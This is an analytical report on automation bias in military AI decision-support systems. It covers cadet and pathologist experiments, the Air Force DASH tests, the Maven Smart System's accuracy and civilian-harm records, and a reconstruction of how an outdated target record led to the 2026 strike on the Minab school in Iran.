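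It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. At West Point the difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 cadets moved again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so the shifts show influence, not error. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot rule out that some moved simply because they were asked again.

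### Faster plans in the DASH experiments

The advice in these studies was no better than chance, so they could reveal overreliance but hardly any benefit. In 2025 the US Air Force tested for benefits in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with the work of its own battle managers.

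DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, tested how people and software choose a weapon for each identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a speech in which Major General Robert Claude said the software was roughly 400 times faster than people, but that not all of its plans were viable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his more guarded tone with the "unbridled enthusiasm" of the press release.

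DASH 3 set the harder task of planning whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Of the people's plans, 48% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best machine system. The officer in charge said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast to other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors.

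The speed gain is so large that most measurement problems would not erase it, although the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Henley gives the gain as "up to 90%", but a drop from 19 minutes to under one would be about 95%. More caution is needed with the quality figures, because they compare the best machine system with typical human performance and give no average for the other systems. The Air Force also has not said how many plans it judged or by what criteria. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added closed airfields and delays by hand.

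The public accounts also don't report whether operators caught the invalid plans. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer spending ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem. Even if 97% were valid, nine of the 300 would not be, and the officer would have to find them or trust software to sort the list. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and said that working with it had increased her trust. Greater trust is a reasonable response to a useful tool, but it also leads people to check the output less.

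### Why better systems get less checking

A more accurate system can make its users more prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking takes effort and almost never finds an error, so after a few hundred correct recommendations it seems like a waste.

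A more accurate system can still be much safer, even if its users show more automation bias. If a system gives 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time, wary users who catch half of its 100 errors will miss 50. If it is right 99% of the time, relaxed users who catch only one of its ten errors will miss nine.

The danger comes when conditions change, for example if the enemy adopts new decoys and the accuracy of both systems drops to 80%. If nobody's habits change, the wary users let 100 errors through and the relaxed users let 180 through. The aircraft and drone experiments cannot show this effect, because their advice was right only about half the time and participants never had a long run of success with it.

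### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely more on a machine when they are short of time. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong suggestion. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

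Under the time limit, experts moved further towards the AI's number, which made such errors larger but no more frequent. A study that only counted errors would therefore have found no harm from time pressure. Findings on time pressure can conflict because studies measure errors differently, but there are other reasons too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less, and suggest that the effect depends on the task.

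The time needed to check advice may explain some of that. A person in a hurry will tend to accept a recommendation when checking it would take longer, as it does for an air defence operator facing an unfamiliar track. A person who already has an answer may instead save time by not reading the advice. An experienced analyst looking at a familiar type of vehicle may be in this position.

In the aircraft study, people switched on AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in how much of the aircraft was visible as well as in time, and they always came last, so any of these differences could have caused the increase.

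### What might help

No study here randomly assigned people to receive training or go without it, so these studies don't show how well training works. The West Point result is encouraging but has too many other possible explanations. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found even suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance, by moving people from the least informed group into the middle. Experience with the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. Among the pathologists, the more experienced relied less on the software.

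Explanations meant to make an AI system less opaque can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues draw on, favours designs that push users to think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. For example, an officer who reads "vehicle shape and heat signature match a launcher" may feel better informed but have nothing new to check. The officer could examine the evidence if the system also linked to the original image and gave the time it was taken.

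Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, or to show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues note that Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance this way, though in a task about planning healthy meals. In both military experiments, on aircraft and drones, participants had to commit to an answer before any advice arrived, and the drone participants also had to rate their confidence. Many still deferred to the advice. Answering first therefore did not prevent overreliance, and without a comparison group that saw the advice first, it is impossible to tell whether it reduced it.

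The drone participants lacked a second source of information. A rule that an analyst must decide before seeing the machine's advice will do more good if the analyst can afterwards check different evidence, such as another sensor, to find out whether the analyst or the machine was right.

People may also stop judging independently after using a system for a long time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people worked with a biased AI and then without it. Their errors did not decrease after the AI was removed, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. If the same happens to analysts, removing a faulty system will not immediately restore their judgment. An armed force that wants people as a backup would need some people who regularly do the work without the machine.

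### From students to wartime staffs

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. The West Point repeat weakens that argument, since the cadets were far better at the task and followed wrong advice less than half as often. But cadets are an uncertain guide to officers, because they spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, had no combat experience to draw on, and had nothing to lose by a mistake. Kahn and colleagues want the same test run on non-commissioned officers and on mid- and late-career officers.

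The tendency to accept wrong advice probably carries over to professionals, since it also appeared in trained pathologists doing work close to their own, but the percentages do not. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not model real targeting procedures. A wartime staff has colleagues, other sensors and weeks to learn a system's weaknesses, all of which should reduce errors. Fatigue, superiors who want results and a system that is usually right could increase them. Staff may also have orders to act on the software's output, in which case an error is due more to the organisation than to any one person's bias. This possibility matters for the strike on the school at Minab in Iran.

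The experiments also leave out errors of omission. Participants at West Point were always shown an aircraft, so the experiment could not test whether they would miss one that the AI failed to flag. A more realistic test would give a working staff a system that is right nearly all the time, run the exercise for several weeks, and introduce a few false targets and a few unflagged real ones near the end. It would measure how many of each the staff caught and how long each check took.

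## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main AI platform for choosing and striking targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for CSET, reports that it had 20,000 active users by 2025. The Pentagon has not said publicly how often those users accept a wrong recommendation.

### From sensor to strike

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, trains models to recognise objects in pictures and video. The Maven Smart System combines the output of those models with other data on one screen. When US forces used the system against Iran in 2026, it drew on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

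The image models scan pictures for vehicles, buildings and people, mark what they find and follow anything that moves. Each model learns from pictures in which a person has labelled the objects. Training one may take 10,000 such pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems and now have everything in one. In his account, which Klare relays, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. The user clicks on the screen to select the target and the strike.

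A test in the summer of 2020 followed the same sequence on a small scale. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps studying satellite images at a base in North Carolina. An AI program had already scanned the images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

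Since late 2024 the platform has reportedly also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Errors in such lists are harder to spot than errors in image recognition. An analyst can look at the picture to see whether an image model has labelled a lorry as a launcher, but has to compare a language model's list with the underlying records to notice that a radar station is missing or ranked too low. If a damage review repeats the system's original identification of a target, any mistake in that identification will carry over into new lists based on the review.

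The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from working for the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. A new language model may make different mistakes, so what users learned about when to trust the old one may no longer apply.

In the 2020 test, people gave approval after the detection and before the message went to the launcher. In the Iran campaign, officers reportedly reviewed every target before anyone issued a strike order. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But by the time an officer decides, software may already have flagged the objects, ranked the targets and suggested the weapons.

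A single screen can also hide disagreements between sources. When commanders used eight or nine systems, a conflict between two of them could reveal an error. A fused display shows such conflicts only if its designers chose to keep them visible. US intelligence maps of Minab in Iran were reportedly outdated, and an outdated record can look as reliable as a current one unless the display shows its date.

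### From drone footage to every command

The Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts sort through huge volumes of drone footage. A Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, led it. Google was the first big technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and Palantir took its place, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026).

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the 2020 test "did not go especially well". But by 2022 the system was central to the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting. *Point, click, destroy* reports that after Russia's invasion that year, the United States also used Maven to send Ukraine what it called "points of interest", spending $1 million a month on cloud computing.

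By early 2026 the system was licensed to every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that year that the system would become a program of record, a status that locks in its use across the military.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

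The best-known evidence of Maven's benefits is that, in exercises, about 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from research at CSET. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on that research to describe how the corps adopted the software. According to C4ISRNET, the benchmark was the time-critical target cell of 2003, which dealt with targets that appeared at short notice.

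The comparison covers how many people each team needed for comparable output, but not how many of their targets were wrong. The 2003 staff were also fighting a war, while the 2022 team was in an exercise, where a target can be a decommissioned tank in a field. Networks and sensors improved a great deal in those 19 years, so a 2022 team with modern equipment and no AI would probably also have needed far fewer than 2,000 people. Such a team would have been a better control group. The count of 20 also presumably leaves out the people elsewhere who label training images and maintain the software.

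Even so, a hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss. According to the 2024 CSET study, staff without Maven collected data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand. Anyone copying coordinates from one system into another can mistype a digit. Software that transfers the coordinates directly removes that source of error and saves time.

The estimated gain in decision speed is much smaller. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* cites a senior targeting officer who thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, a 2.7-fold increase. If the estimate is right, most of the saving in staff comes from gathering and passing on information, and relatively little from faster decisions.

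A more ambitious figure is 1,000 decisions an hour, which C4ISRNET quotes from the 2024 CSET study as "the ultimate goal". A year later, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven could already do this, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". The quotation comes from *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from military action.

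At that rate there are 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people share the work equally. This may be enough to rule out a tractor as a target, but not to check who is in a house. A count that combines rejections and approvals can't be used to work out how much time the approvals received.

### Ammunition and flight plans

Maven has uses other than targeting. During the 2021 Kabul airlift, commanders used it to display aircraft movements and the situation on the ground. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want similar software for two much larger planning tasks.

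A decision-support system could help supply ammunition to artillery units, which run out sooner if software helps them fire faster. It could combine stock reports with data on transport and planned operations, warn which units will run short and suggest how to resupply them. Software could also help schedule air operations. The schedule currently takes 72 hours to prepare, as staff nominate targets, choose weapons for them, allocate aircraft and crews, and send out the orders. If software handled much of the matching of weapons and aircraft to targets, staff could reassign aircraft when something changes instead of waiting for the next cycle.

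Neither system exists yet, and the study infers their gains from what happened in targeting. It identifies data as the main obstacle, ahead of software development. Individual units keep much of the information in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that no other unit uses.

Logistics may be a better place than targeting to learn how far to trust such a system. A wrong forecast can leave a battery without rockets, a serious failure in war, but the staff will soon find out because they can count the rockets. After a strike on the wrong house, the staff may never learn that the target was wrong, in which case they will have no reason to trust the system less.

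### How often Maven is right

Maven's rate of correct identification in tests was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Pentagon data that became public in 2024. These numbers leave out false alarms, so they do not show what share of Maven's flags were correct.

Maven's 60% detection rate can help or hurt a team, depending on how its members divide the task. Suppose the imagery shows 100 tanks, Maven finds 60% of them, people find 84%, and the two make their mistakes independently. Analysts who search all the imagery and then add Maven's detections will find about 94 tanks. Analysts who check only what Maven flags will confirm about 50, fewer than the 84 they would have found without it.

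The second method may still be attractive because it is faster. If it let analysts cover 2.7 times as much imagery, they would confirm about 134 tanks in the time it used to take to find 84, and miss about 133 instead of 16. A commander who wants as many targets as possible would accept that, but not one who must be sure that a road is clear.

Accuracy fell steeply when conditions differed from those in the training pictures. Snow, dense foliage and decoys all reduced it, according to Airwars, and it could drop below 30% in deserts like those of western Iraq, where weather can quickly change the landscape. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms also performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Bot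 Mutiny, citing Manson's book, says the first models were sometimes less than 10% accurate in unfamiliar terrain.

These figures are all years old. The developers have had time to retrain the models since then, and the corps's commander called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory". Yet neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a comparable figure for the system that US forces used in 2026. When Airwars and The Intercept sent questions that year, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply contains no error rate. Without a newer figure, we can't assume either that Maven still misses 40% of what it looks for or that it now works in snow.

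### Two strikes

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three hundred metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

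The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Even if the men were civilians, as Barakat maintains, image recognition did not fail, because there was a vehicle on the road. If the vehicle had been carrying armed men towards the raid, the same detection could have saved American lives. The important question is whether anyone established who was inside before the attack. A detection model cannot do that, and the public accounts do not show what else the commander knew.

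Maven probably contributed to the outcome by detecting the vehicle, which the commander might otherwise never have known about. When a tool finds more objects, people must decide more often whether to attack, so even a staff that is as careful as before can make more mistakes in total.

The other strike came on the night of 2 February 2024, when US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, and sent his family a letter of condolence.

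Airwars asked whether AI had played a part in al-Rawi's death. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of it at any point in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first and means that the military may be unable to learn from the case. If the car was the intended target, the estimate of who was nearby may have been wrong; if it was not, the car may have been misidentified. To tell these errors apart, investigators would need to know which steps the software handled.

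### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny gives the figures in the table, except for the third row, which is calculated from them.

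| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi found no evidence for advocates' claims that AI has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also names other likely causes of the rise and accepts that AI's role is close to impossible to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

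Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore come from the extra strikes, and about 19 from a higher toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to the deaths from extra strikes, since its purpose is to find more targets faster.

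The higher toll per strike is uncertain because it rests on few incidents. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine incidents, and slightly more than one in five of 153 strikes is about 32. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

The timing also suggests another cause. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) reported lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

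Strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. SpaceWar (2019) reported Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes from April to December 2017 and 47 in 2018. The monthly average barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.9 in Maven's first full year, then rose to 12 in early 2019. Maven might have contributed to that later rise if it took a year to become useful, but the timing of the first surge fits the rule change rather than Maven.

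Amnesty's count also suggests that about half of the strikes in Shabibi's "before" period took place under the looser rules. A fairer test would compare those strikes with the ones in 2018, since the same rules applied to both and only Maven was new. But if one strike in seven was harmful, 34 strikes would include only about five harmful ones, too few to detect anything except a very large change.

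Different baselines even give opposite results. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars totals of at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 actions under Bush and Obama, and at least 134 in 276 actions during Trump's first term. On those figures, deaths per 100 actions fell from 88 to 49. This does not show that Maven saved lives either, because the periods differ in much more than software.

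The records have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, gathered much of the information from before 2019. This change of collector partway through the "after" period could affect how many incidents appear in the data. Airwars also includes strikes that the United States has not declared, which can change the count considerably. According to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, alleged strikes rose from seven to 32 in 2023, while declared strikes rose from 13 to 15.

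Official casualty figures can be too low to show any change in harm, whatever its cause. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade.

Over a longer period, the number of strikes in Somalia follows presidential policy. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Maven spread through the US forces under Biden, yet strikes fell by three-quarters. Before-and-after totals can just as easily make the software look beneficial. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's worldwide count of civilian deaths fell from nearly 500 in 2017 to one in 2023, but the withdrawal from Afghanistan is a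 much more likely explanation than Maven.

Shabibi's data therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. They are evidence against a large and obvious fall in harm in Somalia due to Maven. The software could still have had a modest benefit that the data don't reveal, if the looser rules would have made each strike even deadlier without it.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven, and at which step, and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that this is difficult without privileged access. A standard label for AI-generated intelligence products may be part of the solution. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created one because it used AI so routinely. If that label stayed with a target's file until after the strike,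 the military could answer the question Airwars asked about al-Rawi.

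## The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and four months after the strike President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." But satellite pictures, the work of human rights groups and officials' accounts make it possible to trace one false record from a database to the strike. The error began with intelligence that people had failed to update. Officials involved in the inquiry also say that some staff expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated intelligence, but the system's maker denies that it was responsible for doing so.

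### The morning of 28 February

The strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), US officials said that strikes across the country began at 9.45 a.m., and the provincial governor said that the school came under attack at 10.45 a.m.

In the hour between, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an investigation by the Associated Press (AP), describes a father who lived nearby and fetched his ten-year-old son. Two younger relatives told him they would wait for their own father. He heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

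Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the number its researchers identified by name, and at least 95 wounded. The named dead are 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Bloomberg's investigation, which Hindustan Times summarises, also gives 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, a figure that Amnesty International (2026) uses and Airwars treats as the upper end of its range. Early press figures ran from at least 165 in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) to at least 175 in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The list of names is the best supported of these counts, but it is a minimum because the blast left many remains unrecognisable, Iran had shut down the internet, and foreign researchers could not reach the site.

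The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided munitions and that stray weapons did not cause the damage. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, though AP could not confirm the number.

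This makes Minab a different kind of failure from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which software misclassified aircraft in flight. It also counts against an early explanation from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike. He told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). That would explain the strike if the missiles were aimed at the base and hit the school beside it, but if the school itself was the target, someone had put the wrong building on the list.

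### How the record went wrong

The school building had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express reports that the school also gained its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. It had a website and was active on social media. Some pupils were the children of IRGC officers who worked next door, and others came from local families. The building's past and some pupils' family ties to the IRGC did not make the school a military target.

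At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the US military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the target database. A US official told AP much the same. The analyst's discovery was not shared widely enough between agencies, and the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

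The gap between the two systems was part of a wider problem. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, a spokesperson for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both MIDB and MARS, did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

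Outdated imagery may explain less about the strike than it seems to. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had gone up by 2016, so a picture from 2019 should have shown it. An analyst still had to recognise what the wall meant, which is hard without an older picture for comparison. If the date is right, the military's files contained the evidence in the picture as well as in the analyst's note.

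The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, which might have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre's staff, which stopped its work to update the list.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the strike, had its own team for reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that this team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

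### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess and approve the targets. Airwars found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent US or Israeli campaigns did in theirs, including the one in Gaza.

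It is unclear how many of those targets came from software. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first day, while The Decoder reported that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The two figures may count different things, such as new coordinates and a ranking of sites already on file. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. But a person may need as long as before to check whether a building is still a barracks.

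A long target list can take more time to check than a staff has. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are 1,000 targets and a proper check of each takes two hours, or 2,000 staff-hours in total. Fifty reviewers who can each work 20 hours before the attack have only 1,000. They can check 500 targets properly and approve the rest without a proper check, or they can spend one hour on each. To have every target properly checked before it is struck, the commander would have to find 50 more reviewers, delay the attack until each reviewer has worked another 20 hours, or strike fewer targets on the first day.

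Software can help close this gap by gathering the pictures and records for each target. If that cuts the check to one hour, the same 50 people can finish. But the gain disappears if the commander then doubles the list to 2,000 targets. Software that only produces the list faster makes the shortage worse, because the same number of reviewers must check more targets.

The same invented figures give a rough estimate of how the cut to CENTCOM's civilian-harm team affected its capacity to check targets. At two hours per site, one person would need 50 forty-hour weeks to check 1,000 sites, and ten people would need five weeks. So even the full team could not have checked the whole list in the last days before the war, though it could have picked out the riskiest targets. In a quieter year, ten people could have checked about 10,000 sites.

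That slower work matters here because the school was not a fleeting target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who say the compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list the United States has compiled over decades. The building had been separate from the base for about ten years. The rush before the war removed a last chance to correct the record, but it cannot explain why nobody had corrected it earlier.

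### Several reviewers and one record

The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target before the strike. They reportedly remained highly confident throughout that the site was military. Each found that the target matched the record, but the record was wrong, so they all made the same error.

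As a second invented example, suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of the wrong targets they see. If they work independently and from different sources, all three will miss the same wrong target only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all trust the same record, a mistake in it that misleads one will mislead the others, so the extra reviewers add no protection and the three together still miss 10%.

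Most real staffs fall in between. Let s be the share of wrong targets that every reviewer misses because of a common source, and q the chance that a reviewer misses any other wrong target. The share that gets past n reviewers is s + (1 − s)qⁿ. In the middle row of the table, half of each reviewer's misses come from the common source, so s is 5% and q is a little over 5%.

| Share of wrong targets that get through | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
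|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are independent | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared record | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All misses come from a shared record | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding reviewers soon stops helping if they all rely on the same source. In the bottom row, a sixth reviewer who reads the same record catches no additional errors. A sixth reviewer who checks a recent photograph instead, and independently misses 10% of errors, would cut the share that gets through from 10% to 1%.

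Extra reviewers can even do harm if people treat their agreement as evidence. A lawyer who knows that the intelligence and imagery staff have both confirmed a target may reasonably rely on them for the facts and judge only the law. The commander then sees a file with several approvals that look like separate confirmations, though all of them may depend on one old entry.

Independent review also takes time. Reviewing 1,000 targets three separate times, at two hours per review, would take 6,000 staff-hours. The 50 reviewers in the earlier example have 1,000 hours between them, which allows 20 minutes per review. A commander who is short of staff would probably do better with one careful check against a different source than with three quick ones against the same database.

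The US military has an optional procedure, target vetting, that could have supplied such a check by testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Vetting the site would have helped only if staff had looked beyond the target database.

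### People, software or the Pentagon

In an article published by Semafor 18 days after the strike, Albergotti blames people, not AI. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, faulted the staff who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for missing the changes at the site or failing to put them in the database. Albergotti also writes that AI mostly helped the military with unknown or moving targets, and the base at Minab was a known, fixed target.

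Later reporting supports Albergotti's sources on where the error started. People classified the site as military, and a person recorded the correction in a tool that target developers did not use. No account suggests that an AI model misclassified the school as military from imagery. But Albergotti's sources spoke long before the inquiry was nearly complete, and the origin of the error does not explain why it persisted until the attack.

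In September, officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller list of causes: faulty intelligence, old imagery, the shortened timetable, the staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times, they said some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

In the experiments on aircraft and drones, people gave up their own answer when a machine contradicted it. At Minab, by this account, people instead made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current. This may have been reasonable for each individual. If an officer's colleagues all believe that the software checks the age of a record, the officer has little reason to check it again. The fault then lies with an organisation that let its staff believe this without finding out whether it was true.

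The officials' account doesn't show how much difference the belief made. They spoke only of "some" personnel. Reviewers who lacked the time for a full check might have approved the target even if they had known Maven would not warn them. CENTCOM also has reasons to prefer an explanation that puts some of the blame on a contractor's product, although the same officials also blamed CENTCOM's own staffing and intelligence.

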